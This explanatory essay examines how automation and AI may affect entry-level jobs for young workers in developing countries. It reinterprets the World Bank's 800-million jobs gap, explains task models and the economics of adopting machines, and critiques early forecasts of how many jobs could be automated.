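# Automation, technological change and entry-level jobs for young workers in developing countries

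## How many young people are entering work in developing countries, and what jobs do they find?

Automation means using machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Economists have mostly studied its effects on work in rich countries. It matters differently in developing countries, which the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, because so many people there are young. Many people with little experience have earned their first regular wage by sewing clothes, assembling electronics, keeping records or answering customers' calls, and machines or software can now do at least part of each of these jobs. Whether the next generation will find fewer such openings, or only different ones, depends partly on what the technology can do, whether firms in poor countries adopt it, and whom they hire afterwards.

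An entry-level job is one open to someone with little or no work experience, whatever skill it requires. A trainee accountant and a new sewing-machine operator both hold one. Labour force surveys rarely record whether a job is entry-level, so economists usually look at the employment of young people instead, by convention those aged 15 to 24. It is easier to establish how many young people there are than what work they find. The best-known figure on the subject, a shortfall of 800 million jobs, is easy to misread.

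### The size of the cohort

Around 1.2 billion people in developing countries (1,229 million, or roughly 120 million a year) will reach working age between 2025 and 2035, according to *The Global Jobs Challenge*, a World Bank study of population and employment (Chrimes, Kose and Stamm 2026). The study uses United Nations population projections to count everyone who will be between 15 and 24 in 2035, since all of them will have turned 15 during the decade. Its group of "emerging market and developing economies" includes a few high-income countries, but they make little difference to the total. The projection is relatively safe because everyone counted is already alive. The total includes all young people who turn 15, whether they are looking for a job or will be in school for another seven years.

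Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 332 million of the cohort, South Asia for 278 million, and the Middle East and North Africa, where the World Bank now includes Afghanistan and Pakistan, for 170 million. East Asia and the Pacific accounts for 285 million, slightly more than South Asia, because China is very large even though it is ageing. China will have 169 million people aged 15 to 24 in 2035, second only to India's 238 million. But more people in East Asia will leave working age than enter it, so its population aged 15 to 64 will shrink by about 25 million over the decade.

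Few people in Africa are leaving the working-age population. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the young people reaching working age over the coming decade equal 45 per cent of the region's working-age population in 2025, against 19 per cent in East Asia. In Niger and the Central African Republic, the share is more than half. East Asia had its own peak in the decade to 1988, when almost 350 million young people reached working age and its economies grew very quickly. Chrimes and colleagues are cautious about expecting similar growth this time. More young people will reach working age in Sub-Saharan Africa this coming decade than in any before it, and the region starts with lower income per head than any other region had at the start of its peak. Across all developing countries, more than a fifth of the young people reaching working age, some 267 million, will live in countries that the World Bank currently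 classes as fragile or affected by conflict.

### Why low unemployment can go with bad work

The unemployment rate, the usual measure of trouble in a labour market, is the share of the labour force that has no work and is looking for some. In August 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, put the global rate for young people at 12.4 per cent in 2025, or 67 million people. Kanth (2026), who summarised the ILO's findings for the Third World Network, gives the regional rates: 26.2 per cent in the Arab States, 22.6 per cent in Northern Africa and 8.4 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa. By this measure, young people in Sub-Saharan Africa do better than those in northern, southern and western Europe, where the rate is 15 per cent.

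Few young people in poor countries can remain unemployed, because they cannot go without income while they look for a job. Unemployment benefits are rare, and where wage jobs are scarce, the search may fail. *Employment for youth*, a paper on how to measure young people's lack of work, describes how those without support take up any activity that brings in some income, however marginal, and so count as employed. Those whose families can support them may stop looking, and then they drop out of both the labour force and the unemployment rate. Martin Rama, a World Bank economist, made a similar point when the Bank published its 2012 report on jobs. He told journalists that most of the poor work long hours and still earn too little to live on (*For Development, Jobs May Outweigh Growth, World Bank Says*, Global Issues, 2012).

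If this account is right, open unemployment should be highest among young people from better-off families, who can afford to wait for a good job. The data on education are consistent with this. *Graduating into Uncertainty* (Jacques 2026), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reports that 3.9 per cent of Thais aged 15 to 24 were unemployed in 2025, compared with 13.2 per cent of those with post-secondary education. Among the most educated young people, the rate was about 36 per cent in Bangladesh and 43 per cent in Sri Lanka. Waiting is probably not the whole explanation, since Jacques also describes a mismatch between what graduates have learned and what firms want. Either way, a country can have high unemployment among graduates and low unemployment among other young people, and the low rate does not show that the labour market is healthy.

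A second measure, NEET ("not in employment, education or training"), also includes young people who are not looking for work. The ILO counted 257 million of them worldwide in 2025, a fifth of everyone aged 15 to 24, up from 19.7 per cent in 2023. At least 190 million of them were therefore not officially unemployed. Two in three were women. The rate was 27.4 per cent for young women and 13.1 per cent for young men, although the two sexes now enrol in school equally. Kanth lists unpaid care work, discrimination and a lack of decent jobs among the causes. In low-income countries the overall rate is 27.9 per cent, according to Lennon's *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, an account of another ILO study from January 2026.

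The NEET rate is also incomplete, because it doesn't count anyone who has a job of any kind, even a boy who sells phone credit for a few hours a day. His work is informal, meaning that it has no legal or social protection. In poor countries, informal employment includes most self-employment and most work on family farms or in family shops. Nearly nine in ten workers aged 15 to 29 in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in informal employment, according to ILO figures that UN News reported in *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again*.

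Much of this work is in farming. In a March 2026 note, Chrimes and colleagues put agriculture's share of employment at almost half in Sub-Saharan Africa and more than a quarter in South Asia and in East Asia. Those shares cover workers of all ages, but farming does employ many young people. Outside farming, young people without an employer typically work for themselves, or help a relative who does, by trading, carrying loads, cooking, doing repairs or driving. Wage jobs with a contract are the exception, even a few years later. Two in three workers aged 25 to 29 in these countries are still in what the ILO calls insecure work, meaning own-account work or temporary wage jobs. In high-income countries, three in four workers of that age have secure paid employment.

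Two facts suggest that many informal workers could not find a wage job, though some prefer to work for themselves. First, more than half of all workers in Sub-Saharan Africa live below the moderate poverty line, as Lennon notes. Second, Chrimes and colleagues estimated how wage employment and self-employment respond to output in 76 countries, and found that faster growth tends to go with more wage employment and less self-employment. This suggests that people leave self-employment when firms start hiring.

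### Where the 400 million jobs come from

World Bank president Ajay Banga said in Sydney in September 2024 that 1.2 billion young people in emerging markets would look for a job over the next ten years, but the job market would have places for only 420 million of them, according to Timeturk's *World Bank chief says 1.2B young people to look for jobs*. That would leave nearly 800 million "without a clear path to prosperity".

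The figures have since changed. *The Surest Path out of Poverty*, a 2025 World Bank web page, repeated the 420 million figure but described it as the number of jobs these economies would generate. The World Bank's annual report gives a figure of 400 million jobs in the next decade. In February 2026, Banga wrote in *How to create jobs for the world's 1.2 billion new workers* of about 400 million jobs over "10 to 15 years".

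The 2026 study by Chrimes and colleagues projects that of the 1.2 billion young people reaching working age, "just over 400 million would be employed in 2035", while about 300 million would be not in employment, education or training (NEET). The study calls this an illustrative extrapolation and warns that employment projections are highly sensitive to their assumptions. The 420 million figure from 2024 is most likely the same estimate, rounded differently. The 1.2 billion figure fits a period of ten years rather than fifteen, because at 120 million a year, some 1.8 billion young people would reach working age in fifteen years.

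The study's figure is the number of people in the cohort who will have some kind of work in 2035, when the oldest of them are 24. The larger error is to read it as the number of jobs that developing economies will create. In 2025, 43.3 per cent of young men and 30.6 per cent of young women in the world had work, or about 37 per cent overall. If the same share of the new cohort worked in 2035, roughly 450 million would have jobs. A share of one third, which is plausible if more of them stay at school, gives 410 million. The study's figure is therefore close to what anyone would get by assuming that young people go on working at about today's rates, and it contains very little information about how many jobs firms will offer.

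### Why the gap is not a forecast of unemployment

The difference between 1.2 billion and 400 million is 800 million people, whom some commentators have taken to be the future unemployed. Aliran's *What the World Bank gets wrong about jobs in developing countries*, a critical commentary from Malaysia, interprets the gap as leading to widespread unemployment, and Banga's own wording makes that reading easy.

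Most of the 800 million will be students. The Center for Global Development's post *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs* divides the cohort into just over 400 million with jobs, some 300 million NEET and the remaining 500 million or so in education or training. Many of the 300 million will be ill, caring for children or relatives, or no longer looking for work. If 410 million of the cohort have work and the youth unemployment rate stays at 12.4 per cent, the labour force will be about 468 million (410 million divided by 0.876). About 58 million of them will be unemployed, which is less than a tenth of the 800 million.

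There is another way to read "400 million jobs", as a net addition to the jobs that exist today. On that reading the shortfall comes out wrong for a different reason, because older workers retire and die, and some of their jobs pass to younger people. Chrimes and colleagues compare three ways of counting how many jobs the decade requires:

| Method | What it counts, 2025–2035 | Developing countries | Sub-Saharan Africa |
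|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | People who turn 15 | 1.2 billion | 332 million |
| Working-age | Growth of the population aged 15 to 64 | 447 million | 234 million |
| Ratio | Jobs that would keep each country's 2010–19 employment rate | 269 million | 168 million |

If developing countries did add 400 million jobs to those they have, their employment rates would rise, because this is well above the 269 million they need to keep the same share of adults in work. The 800 million figure comes from subtracting extra jobs from the number of young people. A consistent comparison would be between young people and the jobs young people will have, or between extra adults and extra jobs.

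The lower figures are not necessarily correct. The ratio method uses the employment rates of the 2010s as its standard, but in many countries those rates were poor and most workers had informal jobs. It also assumes that young workers can take the jobs that old workers leave. Chrimes and colleagues point out that the two groups usually differ in skills and schooling, and a vacancy in China does not help a school-leaver in Nigeria.

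Earlier estimates varied just as much with their assumptions. In 2012 the World Bank estimated that 600 million jobs would be needed over fifteen years just to keep employment rates constant. Bloom, McKenna and Prettner (2018) estimated 734 million for 2010 to 2030, because they allowed for changes in how many people want work and set unemployment targets of 4 per cent for adults and 8 per cent for young people. Chrimes and colleagues cite a study in which the number of jobs India needs by 2030 ranges from 60 million to 148 million, depending only on the assumed rate of labour force participation.

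Comparing growth in the working-age population with past job growth gives a sounder warning, since both are net figures. Chrimes and colleagues expect that, in almost every country in Sub-Saharan Africa and about three-quarters of those in the Middle East and North Africa, the working-age population will grow by more people a year up to 2035 than the number of jobs added annually between 2010 and 2019. *What four charts reveal about the global jobs challenge*, a companion article from the World Bank, reports that the share of young people not in employment, education or training (NEET) rose between 2013 and 2023 in almost three-quarters of the countries with high proportions of young people, but in only a third of the others. Poverty or conflict may account for part of this correlation.

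The 500 million students will still be looking for work by the late 2030s, and with more years of schooling they are likely to want the kind of job that is scarcest. The poorest countries will not record mass unemployment even if firms hire almost nobody. Lennon reports that the ILO expects employment in low-income countries to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, six times as fast as in upper-middle-income ones. Some of that growth will be in firms, but in countries where nearly nine in ten young workers are informal, most of it is likely to be people making work for themselves, on smaller plots and in more crowded markets. This affects earnings but hardly changes the unemployment rate.

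### What a first wage job is worth

A street trader and a factory worker may earn similar amounts in their first year, but the factory job does more for later job prospects. This is partly because the worker learns how to run a machine or keep accounts, and how a firm organises its day. The job also gives her evidence that she is reliable. Employers cannot see this directly, so they look for applicants whom someone has already vouched for, usually by employing them. A street trader may be just as capable, but she has no reference or job title that a stranger would recognise.

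According to UN News, the ILO attributes the poor youth labour market partly to an "experience paradox", in which employers demand extensive experience even for entry-level posts. Where this is common, people who miss a first job also miss later jobs that require experience, and their loss in earnings can grow with age. Long spells outside both work and school do similar damage. Kanth notes that young people who have been NEET find it very hard to return and build a stable career.

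The size of the loss is harder to estimate in poor countries. A high share of workers aged 25 to 29 are in insecure work, which could mean that a bad start has lasting effects, but could equally mean that there are few secure jobs for anyone. People who get a wage job at eighteen also tend to have more schooling or better-connected families, which would raise their later earnings anyway.

Young people's job prospects rise and fall with the economy more than other people's do. Across developing countries, Chrimes and colleagues find that an extra percentage point of output growth goes with about half a point of extra growth in youth employment over three years, well above the figure for workers as a whole. The link is much weaker in the countries whose working-age populations are growing most, though that result rests on only eight countries. Young people there may see little change in their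 prospects even in good years.

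## How can a new technology close or open entry-level jobs?

In a good year firms have more work and hire more young people. A new technology also changes how much of that work people do, and which people do it. Economists used to see this mainly as a race between education and technology, in which machines raised the demand for educated workers. *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022) describes how they moved from this "education race" to studying the separate tasks within jobs, and then to a race between automation and the creation of new tasks.

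### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work that produces something, and a skill as a worker's ability to perform tasks. A garment worker may fetch cloth, sew seams, check stitches and clear a jammed needle. A machine that sews seams takes over one of these tasks. The number of workers the factory then needs depends on how much of the day they spent sewing seams, and on whether the factory uses the time saved to make more clothes.

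Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how often a person does it or how boring it is. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is a routine manual task, and much of what bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do was routine cognitive work. Because employers can write down the steps, these tasks are quick to teach, so many have gone to beginners, but they are also easy to program.

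A nonroutine task is one that people can do without being able to state the rules they follow. In 2003, driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were cited as nonroutine. Machines now do both, because they learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. "Routine" therefore describes what conventional software and factory machinery can do, but it is a poor guide to the limits of AI.

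Autor and colleagues add that a machine can take over much of a job without copying everything the worker does. Cash machines, for example, took over much of the work of bank tellers although they could not make conversation with customers. Firms can also rearrange a workplace to make a hard task easy. A robot that cannot find a part in a heap may work well if the part always arrives in the same spot.

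In their model, firms need both routine tasks, which computers can do in place of people, and other tasks that only people can do. As computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls at the same rate, because no firm will pay a person more for a calculation than a computer would cost. Workers who are nearly as good at other work then move to it. Cheaper calculation also makes the people who use the results more productive, so demand for those workers rises.

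American data fit this prediction loosely. Industries where routine tasks made up ten percentage points more of the work in 1960 ranked about 19 places higher, on a scale of 100, in computer use by 1997. But the routine share explained only a tenth of the differences in computer use between industries.

### When a machine is worth buying

A firm buys a machine when it costs less than the workers it would replace. For example, a hypothetical machine that costs 12,000 dollars a year and does the work of two people saves money only where a worker costs more than 6,000 dollars a year. In a country where a worker costs 1,800 dollars a year, the firm would spend 12,000 dollars to save 3,600, so it has no financial reason to automate the job, even though the job is just as easy to automate there.

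The threshold moves with the firm's circumstances, as these variations on the same invented machine show:

| Circumstances | The machine pays if a worker costs more than |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 6,000 dollars a year |
| The machine's yearly cost halves | 3,000 dollars |
| The machine also prevents 4,000 dollars a year of rejected goods | 4,000 dollars |
| The firm borrows at 20 per cent interest instead of 8 per cent | about 9,500 dollars |
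| Power cuts stop the machine a quarter of the time | 8,000 dollars |

Falling machine prices are the most obvious threat to low-wage jobs, but in this example the machine's cost would have to fall by 70 per cent before it paid for itself at a wage of 1,800 dollars. Quality requirements can make automation worthwhile sooner. If a foreign buyer insists on seams that hand work often gets wrong, the machine pays for itself at that wage once it saves 8,400 dollars a year in rejected goods and lost orders. An export factory may therefore automate while a neighbouring workshop that sews for the local market does not.

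Expensive credit and unreliable power protect jobs, but only by making new machines less worthwhile. The interest row is based on a loan of 80,000 dollars repaid over ten years. Power cuts discourage automation only to the extent that the new machine depends more on electricity than the old method did, because they also stop electric sewing machines, whose operators are still paid in full while idle.

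Firms do not need such a loan to buy software. A hypothetical subscription of 240 dollars a year would pay for itself if it saved a clerk who earns 1,800 dollars a year about seven weeks of work annually. Yet AI software was spreading more slowly in poor countries than in rich ones in April 2025, according to the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which suggests that cost is not the only obstacle. An internet user in a high-income country was then 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although the share of jobs suited to such software was only three times as high. Firms that do not use AI mainly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs. In six developing countries, exporters and well-managed firms used AI more than others, but they differ from other firms in many ways, so exporting may not be the cause.

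The adoption rule also assumes an employer who chooses between a machine and a worker. But almost 90 per cent of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half of all workers there are self-employed. When a tailor who works alone buys a better sewing machine, she has no employee to replace. She makes more clothes, perhaps taking business from other tailors nearby.

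### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

When a firm does install the machine, the number of jobs can fall or rise. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who extended the task model in papers of 2018 and 2019, explain the result by three effects. The displacement effect reduces demand for labour when a machine takes over a task. The productivity effect raises demand for labour when automation lowers costs and output grows. The reinstatement effect raises it when new tasks for people appear.

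For a single industry, a simple formula puts them together:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 + g) × (1 − d + r)

Here *d* is the share of the labour in each unit of output that machines take over, *r* is the labour that new tasks add back, as a share of the same total, and *g* is the growth in output from lower costs.

Suppose that wages make up 30 per cent of the cost of a shirt and that machines take over a fifth of the labour without creating new tasks for workers. The factory saves wages worth 6 per cent of its original costs. If the machines cost 5 per cent of the original total, the shirt becomes only 1 per cent cheaper. Sales might then rise by 2 per cent, and the factory loses about 18 per cent of its jobs (1.02 × 0.8 = 0.816). If the machines cost only 1 per cent, the shirt becomes 5 per cent cheaper and sales might rise by 10 per cent, but the factory still loses 12 per cent of its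 jobs. But a factory that competes for export orders with similar shirts from a dozen countries might sell 25 per cent more after the same 5 per cent price cut, and it would then need as many workers as before.

The worst case for workers is thus a machine that is only slightly cheaper than they are, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Low-wage countries are especially prone to it, because a machine that has only just become competitive with a wage of 1,800 dollars saves its owner almost nothing. It removes jobs and brings hardly any of the output growth that could create new ones.

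Some of the productivity effect appears in other industries, as customers spend what they have saved or growing firms buy more services. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in the parts of the United States most exposed to them. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to Germany between 1994 and 2014. Factories lost jobs there too, but local services, especially business services, gained enough to offset the losses. A town needs such services nearby to make up for lost factory jobs in this way.

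New tasks can create entry-level jobs on a large scale. Autor and colleagues note that nineteenth-century office technology sharply raised the demand for clerks, and that computers later took over clerks' work. The new tasks that have come with AI so far look less promising for school-leavers in poor countries. The World Bank reports that in the first half of 2025, the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40 per cent of such advertisements in low- and middle-income countries in 2024.

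The formula does not cover who can get the jobs it counts, and two technologies that take over the same amount of work can have opposite effects on beginners. If software drafts the simple letters and leaves the difficult ones, the employer wants someone experienced. If it supplies the expertise, people without that expertise can do the job, as when a navigation app lets a newcomer to a city drive a taxi. The World Bank points out that employment in an occupation can grow for this reason.

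### Why newcomers bear the cost first

In an illustrative firm with 1,000 workers, 150 leave each year to retire, move or take other jobs, and the firm recruits 150 replacements. If a new machine means it needs 50 fewer people, it recruits 100. Nobody loses a job and the workforce shrinks by only 5 per cent, but openings fall by a third.

If the firm needs 50 fewer people only once, recruitment almost recovers the following year, and the damage falls on a single year's school-leavers. If it needs 50 fewer every year, the openings keep shrinking, because fewer people leave a smaller workforce and need replacing. In that case, the firm recruits 425 people over five years instead of 750, without dismissing anyone.

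Firms have good reasons to cut hiring instead of laying off workers. Dismissals can bring severance pay and disputes, and experienced workers know the plant. In a study of unions and automation, Huetsch argues that such considerations push firms to adjust through hiring. Where firms can dismiss people freely, existing workers bear more of the job losses. High turnover also reduces the effect on newcomers. If 400 workers leave a firm each year and it needs 50 fewer, it still hires 350, a cut of only an eighth.

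Dauth and colleagues found evidence of this in German social security records, which follow workers from job to job. The loss of factory work fell mostly on young people just starting out. Workers already in the plants stayed with their employers longer, often in new and better-paid roles, although those who had to leave lost earnings. When fewer workers leave, there are even fewer openings. If 30 of the 150 leavers in the example also stay because of the machine, the firm recruits only 70 people, less than half the usual number. In Europe as a whole, robots raised employment, especially in countries with low or average labour costs, mainly because fewer people left or lost their jobs, according to *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022). Total employment can therefore look healthy while newcomers find fewer openings.

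Young Germans did not necessarily end up worse off. They started in the growing service sector instead of in factories, and more of them chose college over vocational training, so Dauth and colleagues think the long-run effect on them may even be positive. Young people in Malawi have far fewer service firms to work for.

### What happens to the career ladder

A firm that recruits 425 people instead of 750 will have fewer people to promote ten years later. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study this problem in a model where people work for two periods. They can work in a traditional sector, which requires no experience, or in a modern sector, where doing junior work when young qualifies them for senior work when older. Machines can do only the junior work.

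Their wage equations show why small savings from automation do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a junior earns 4,000 dollars a year and a senior 6,000, and that machines then do junior work 10 per cent more cheaply. Junior pay falls to 3,600 dollars. Firms get more junior work done, which makes each senior more valuable, so senior pay rises to about 6,440 dollars. The two wages add up to slightly more than before, but a larger share comes later in the career. If a young person values later pay at two-thirds of the same amount today, the career is worth about 7,890 dollars to her instead of 8,000. Some people who would only just have chosen this career enter the traditional sector instead, and a generation later the economy has fewer experienced workers and produces less.

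Large savings have the opposite effect. If machines halved the cost of junior work, senior pay would rise so much that the career would be worth about 8,350 dollars, and more people would enter it. Workers who are already senior when the machines arrive gain either way, because they earned the old wage as juniors.

Asriyan and colleagues checked the mechanism against American data on robots. Industries where automation was concentrated in junior tasks lost more jobs, their workers became older on average, and pay rose more steeply with age. In their simulation of the American economy, robots raised total output but barely raised market output, because so many people left the labour force.

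The model only partly fits poor countries. It assumes that any young person can get a junior job and that some turn one down because the pay comes too late. Where more people want factory or office jobs than firms will hire, experienced workers would be scarce because there are too few junior openings, and making those jobs more attractive would do little good.

### Machines in other countries

Automation abroad can eliminate jobs in a poor country even when low wages discourage local firms from buying machines. Suppose the illustrative machine replaces two workers in a rich country who cost 40,000 dollars each. Before the machine existed, their work cost 80,000 dollars there and 3,600 dollars in the poor country, a difference too large for even slow and expensive shipping to cancel. With the machine, the work costs 12,000 dollars in the rich country. The factory in the poor country now keeps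 the order only if distance, delay and the risk of mistakes cost its customer less than 8,400 dollars. If they cost more, the customer may bring production home, which economists call reshoring.

Service jobs are also exposed to automation abroad. Business process outsourcing (call-centre and office work that firms do for clients) employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, according to the World Bank. An American bank can replace a Filipino agent with software even if her employer has not bought any. After ChatGPT appeared, hiring in South Asia slowed more at firms with foreign owners or customers than at purely local ones.

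Automation in one country can also create jobs in another. A German carmaker that cuts its costs by automating sells more cars, and each car still needs wiring, seat covers and rubber. If its output rises by 10 per cent and the wiring work has not been automated, a supplier in Tunisia needs about 10 per cent more people to do it. AI also creates demand for suppliers. Goods used to build and run AI systems have grown from about 13 per cent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 per cent, and producing them employs people in mines, on building sites and in electronics factories who may never use AI. The World Bank cautions that a small number of firms and countries capture most of the value.

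Trade can also shift the productivity effect abroad. When a Bangladeshi factory automates and its shirts become cheaper, much of the saving goes to shoppers in Europe, who spend it mostly in their own countries. Bangladesh gains jobs if the factory wins enough extra orders or its owners invest their profits locally.

### Why lost jobs turn into crowded markets

In a simple model of a labour market, people who lose their jobs bid wages down until other firms hire them. This adjustment works badly where there is surplus labour, meaning that many more people want wage jobs at the going rate than firms want to employ. People who lose their jobs there add slightly to the number already waiting for wage work, most of whom do informal work in the meantime.

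Suppose 100 street traders in a town earn 500 dollars a day between them, or 5 dollars each. A factory stops recruiting, and 20 young people who would have worked there start selling fruit and phone credit instead. If the town's customers have no more money to spend, 120 traders now share the same 500 dollars, and each earns about 4.17 dollars. The newcomers together earn about 83 dollars a day, all of which the existing traders would otherwise have earned. A labour force survey would record 20 more people in work and no rise in unemployment.

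The example is extreme, since newcomers may offer new goods or services, and spending also rises in a growing town. But it shows that in a crowded market, the loss of factory jobs also hurts people who never had a chance of getting one. Asriyan and colleagues leave out this harm. In their model, each extra worker in the traditional sector produces as much as the last, so a new arrival doesn't reduce what anyone else earns.

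The statistics can also hide a serious loss of entry-level jobs because modern firms employ so few people. According to the World Bank, finance, professional services, and information and communication technology provided only 2 per cent of jobs in Kenya but 19 per cent of its economic growth between 2006 and 2019. If those firms stopped hiring beginners, total employment would hardly change.

Graduates are a partial exception, since more of them can afford to wait for a job. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have built industries that sell office services abroad, and many of the region's unemployed are educated young people. If software takes over such work, some of the job losses will probably show up in the unemployment rate.

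## Why did early forecasts say that most jobs in poor countries could be automated?

Economists made the best-known forecasts of automation in poor countries between 2013 and 2018. They put the share of jobs at high risk at 69 per cent in India, 77 per cent in China and 85 per cent in Ethiopia. These forecasts are now dated, because they predate generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images) and the earliest of them looked ahead only "a decade or two". The forecasters estimated what machines could do, but largely left open whether a firm would gain by buying them and whom it would hire afterwards.

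### How two Oxford researchers rated American jobs

The forecasts for poor countries build on a paper about the United States. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how many American jobs computers and robots could take over. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation's tasks and the skills it requires. They had usable data on 702 occupations, which employed about 138 million people.

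They began by hand-labelling the 70 of these occupations they felt most confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each job description and asked whether the best computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and otherwise a 0. Data-entry clerks were a clear 1 and the clergy a clear 0, according to *Technology at Work v2.0* (Frey, Osborne and colleagues, 2016), a report by Oxford researchers and the bank Citi.

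To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET scores for abilities and working conditions that engineers find hard to automate. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces), two concern creativity, and four concern dealing with people, such as negotiating and caring for others. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly into crates is medium and performing open-heart surgery is high.

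A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, then worked out how the nine scores go together with the labels. For each occupation it calculates a number *f*, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those that the experts labelled 1. It turns this number into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, an *f* of 1 gives 73 per cent and an *f* of 2 gives 88 per cent. Frey and Osborne called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was above 70 per cent. These occupations accounted for 47 per cent of American employment, or about 65 million jobs. They included most work in transport and logistics, much office support work, and factory production.

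Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half. Given one occupation that the experts had labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the experts labelled consistently, but not that they were right about the future. The 70 labelled occupations were also the easy cases, so the classifier was probably less reliable on the many jobs in between.

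The 47 per cent is the share of jobs in occupations classed as high risk, not the share of jobs that would disappear. If two occupations each employ a million people, and their probabilities of automation are 72 and 68 per cent, the method counts all the jobs in the first as high risk and none in the second, because the cutoff falls between them. Each probability is an estimate of whether machines could do the entire job. It does not indicate when they could do so, and it does not take into account wages or the price of the machines.

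Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," and said that cheap labour, regulation and public resistance might delay automation. But they also suggested that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, and they expected computers to replace most transport workers fairly soon. So they, as well as journalists, turned a statement about technology into a prediction about jobs. They had written of an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", but the Oxford Martin School's announcement of *Technology at Work v2.0* (2016) described the 47 per cent as jobs at risk "over the next two decades".

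### How the estimate reached Ethiopia

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* applied the method to developing countries and found that, from a purely technological standpoint, machines could take over two-thirds of all jobs there. The share was higher than in rich countries because rich countries had already lost many of the jobs that machines do well.

The World Bank did not expect automation to happen quickly. Only about a third of urban jobs in its sample of developing countries involved any computer, phone or similar technology. Low wages made machines less profitable, and more of the work was manual and didn't follow a fixed routine. Its chart therefore gives both the share of jobs in each country that could technically be automated and a lower share that allows for the years a new technology takes to arrive.

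The higher share became famous. Frey and colleagues charted it for a list of countries, from 55 per cent in Uzbekistan through 65 per cent in Nigeria and 72 per cent in Thailand to 85 per cent in Ethiopia, against an average of 57 per cent in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. They noted that poorer countries tended to have higher shares. They also wrote that automating many of these jobs was "not yet economically feasible" because labour was so cheap, and they expected disruption to reach the developing world later than rich countries. But a reader who saw only the chart would have concluded that automation was a bigger threat to jobs in Ethiopia than in Germany.

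Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017), a short piece on Africa from an American think tank, gave both the World Bank's higher and lower shares of jobs that could be automated, and judged that low wages and slow adoption would probably delay job losses. The summary of Frey (2019), in *Technology at Work v4.0*, lists India's 69 per cent and China's 77 per cent as if both countries belonged to the OECD, and does not mention the lower shares.

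The ILO separately estimated that about 56 per cent of salaried jobs in Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam were at high risk of displacement "in the next couple of decades", according to UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia* (2016). It was most worried about the textile, clothing and footwear industries, which employed more than nine million people, most of them women. It thought European and American buyers might bring production home, but said mass displacement was not imminent.

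The ILO counted only salaried jobs, so its figure leaves out market traders and family farmers. It is narrower than the World Bank's two-thirds but more meaningful, because a salaried worker has an employer who could replace her with a machine. But Cher (2016) reported in *Millions of Asean jobs at risk from automation* that most companies said they were not adopting new technology because it was still expensive. Among small and medium-sized firms, those that did adopt it were mostly foreign-owned or direct suppliers to foreign companies.

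### Why American job descriptions mislead

O*NET describes jobs as Americans do them. Anyone who uses it to rate jobs in Ethiopia has to assume that people with the same job title do much the same work in both countries. That may be roughly true of machine operators in export factories, but it is a poor assumption for farmers and traders, the two largest groups of workers in most low-income countries.

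The sales jobs that Frey and Osborne rated as high risk include cashiers and counter clerks. These workers typically take payment at fixed prices in a shop whose layout already suits machines. A woman who sells tomatoes at a market in Ghana is also a sales worker, but she bargains with wholesalers, persuades passers-by to buy, decides which customers can have credit and carries her stock through a crowded lane. Frey and Osborne counted negotiation and persuasion among their nine obstacles to automation. If they had rated her work instead of her job title, they would probably have put her at much lower risk.

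Frey and Osborne thought that farm vehicles would soon drive themselves. That matters to a labourer on a large, level farm that already uses tractors, but less to a smallholder, who may own no vehicle, grow maize and beans together on a steep hectare, keep goats and mend her own tools. Frey and Osborne also argued that robots cope badly with unstructured surroundings such as homes, which are cluttered with irregular objects. Factories and warehouses are easier because people designed them for wheeled equipment. By that argument, a small mixed farm should be among the last workplaces to automate.

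American job descriptions can also understate how much of a job in a poor country a machine could do. A clerk who still copies figures into a ledger by hand, for example, does more routine work than an American clerk whose computer does the copying. Overall, though, using these descriptions probably made the estimated shares too high in the poorest countries, because so many people there farm or trade.

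### Rating workers' tasks instead of their job titles

The main objection to the method, which also applies in rich countries, came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that even "high-risk" occupations contain many tasks that are hard to automate. For example, if bookkeeping has a 98 per cent probability of automation, the older method counts all of a hypothetical 100 bookkeepers as being at high risk. But if 80 of them also deal with angry customers or train new colleagues, and those tasks are hard for a machine, then a machine could entirely do only the other 20 jobs.

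Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks individual workers do and found that machines could take over an average of only 9 per cent of jobs across 21 OECD countries, from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. Even these jobs would not necessarily disappear, they argued, because workers can switch to other tasks and new technology also creates jobs. But they expected less educated workers to be hurt most.

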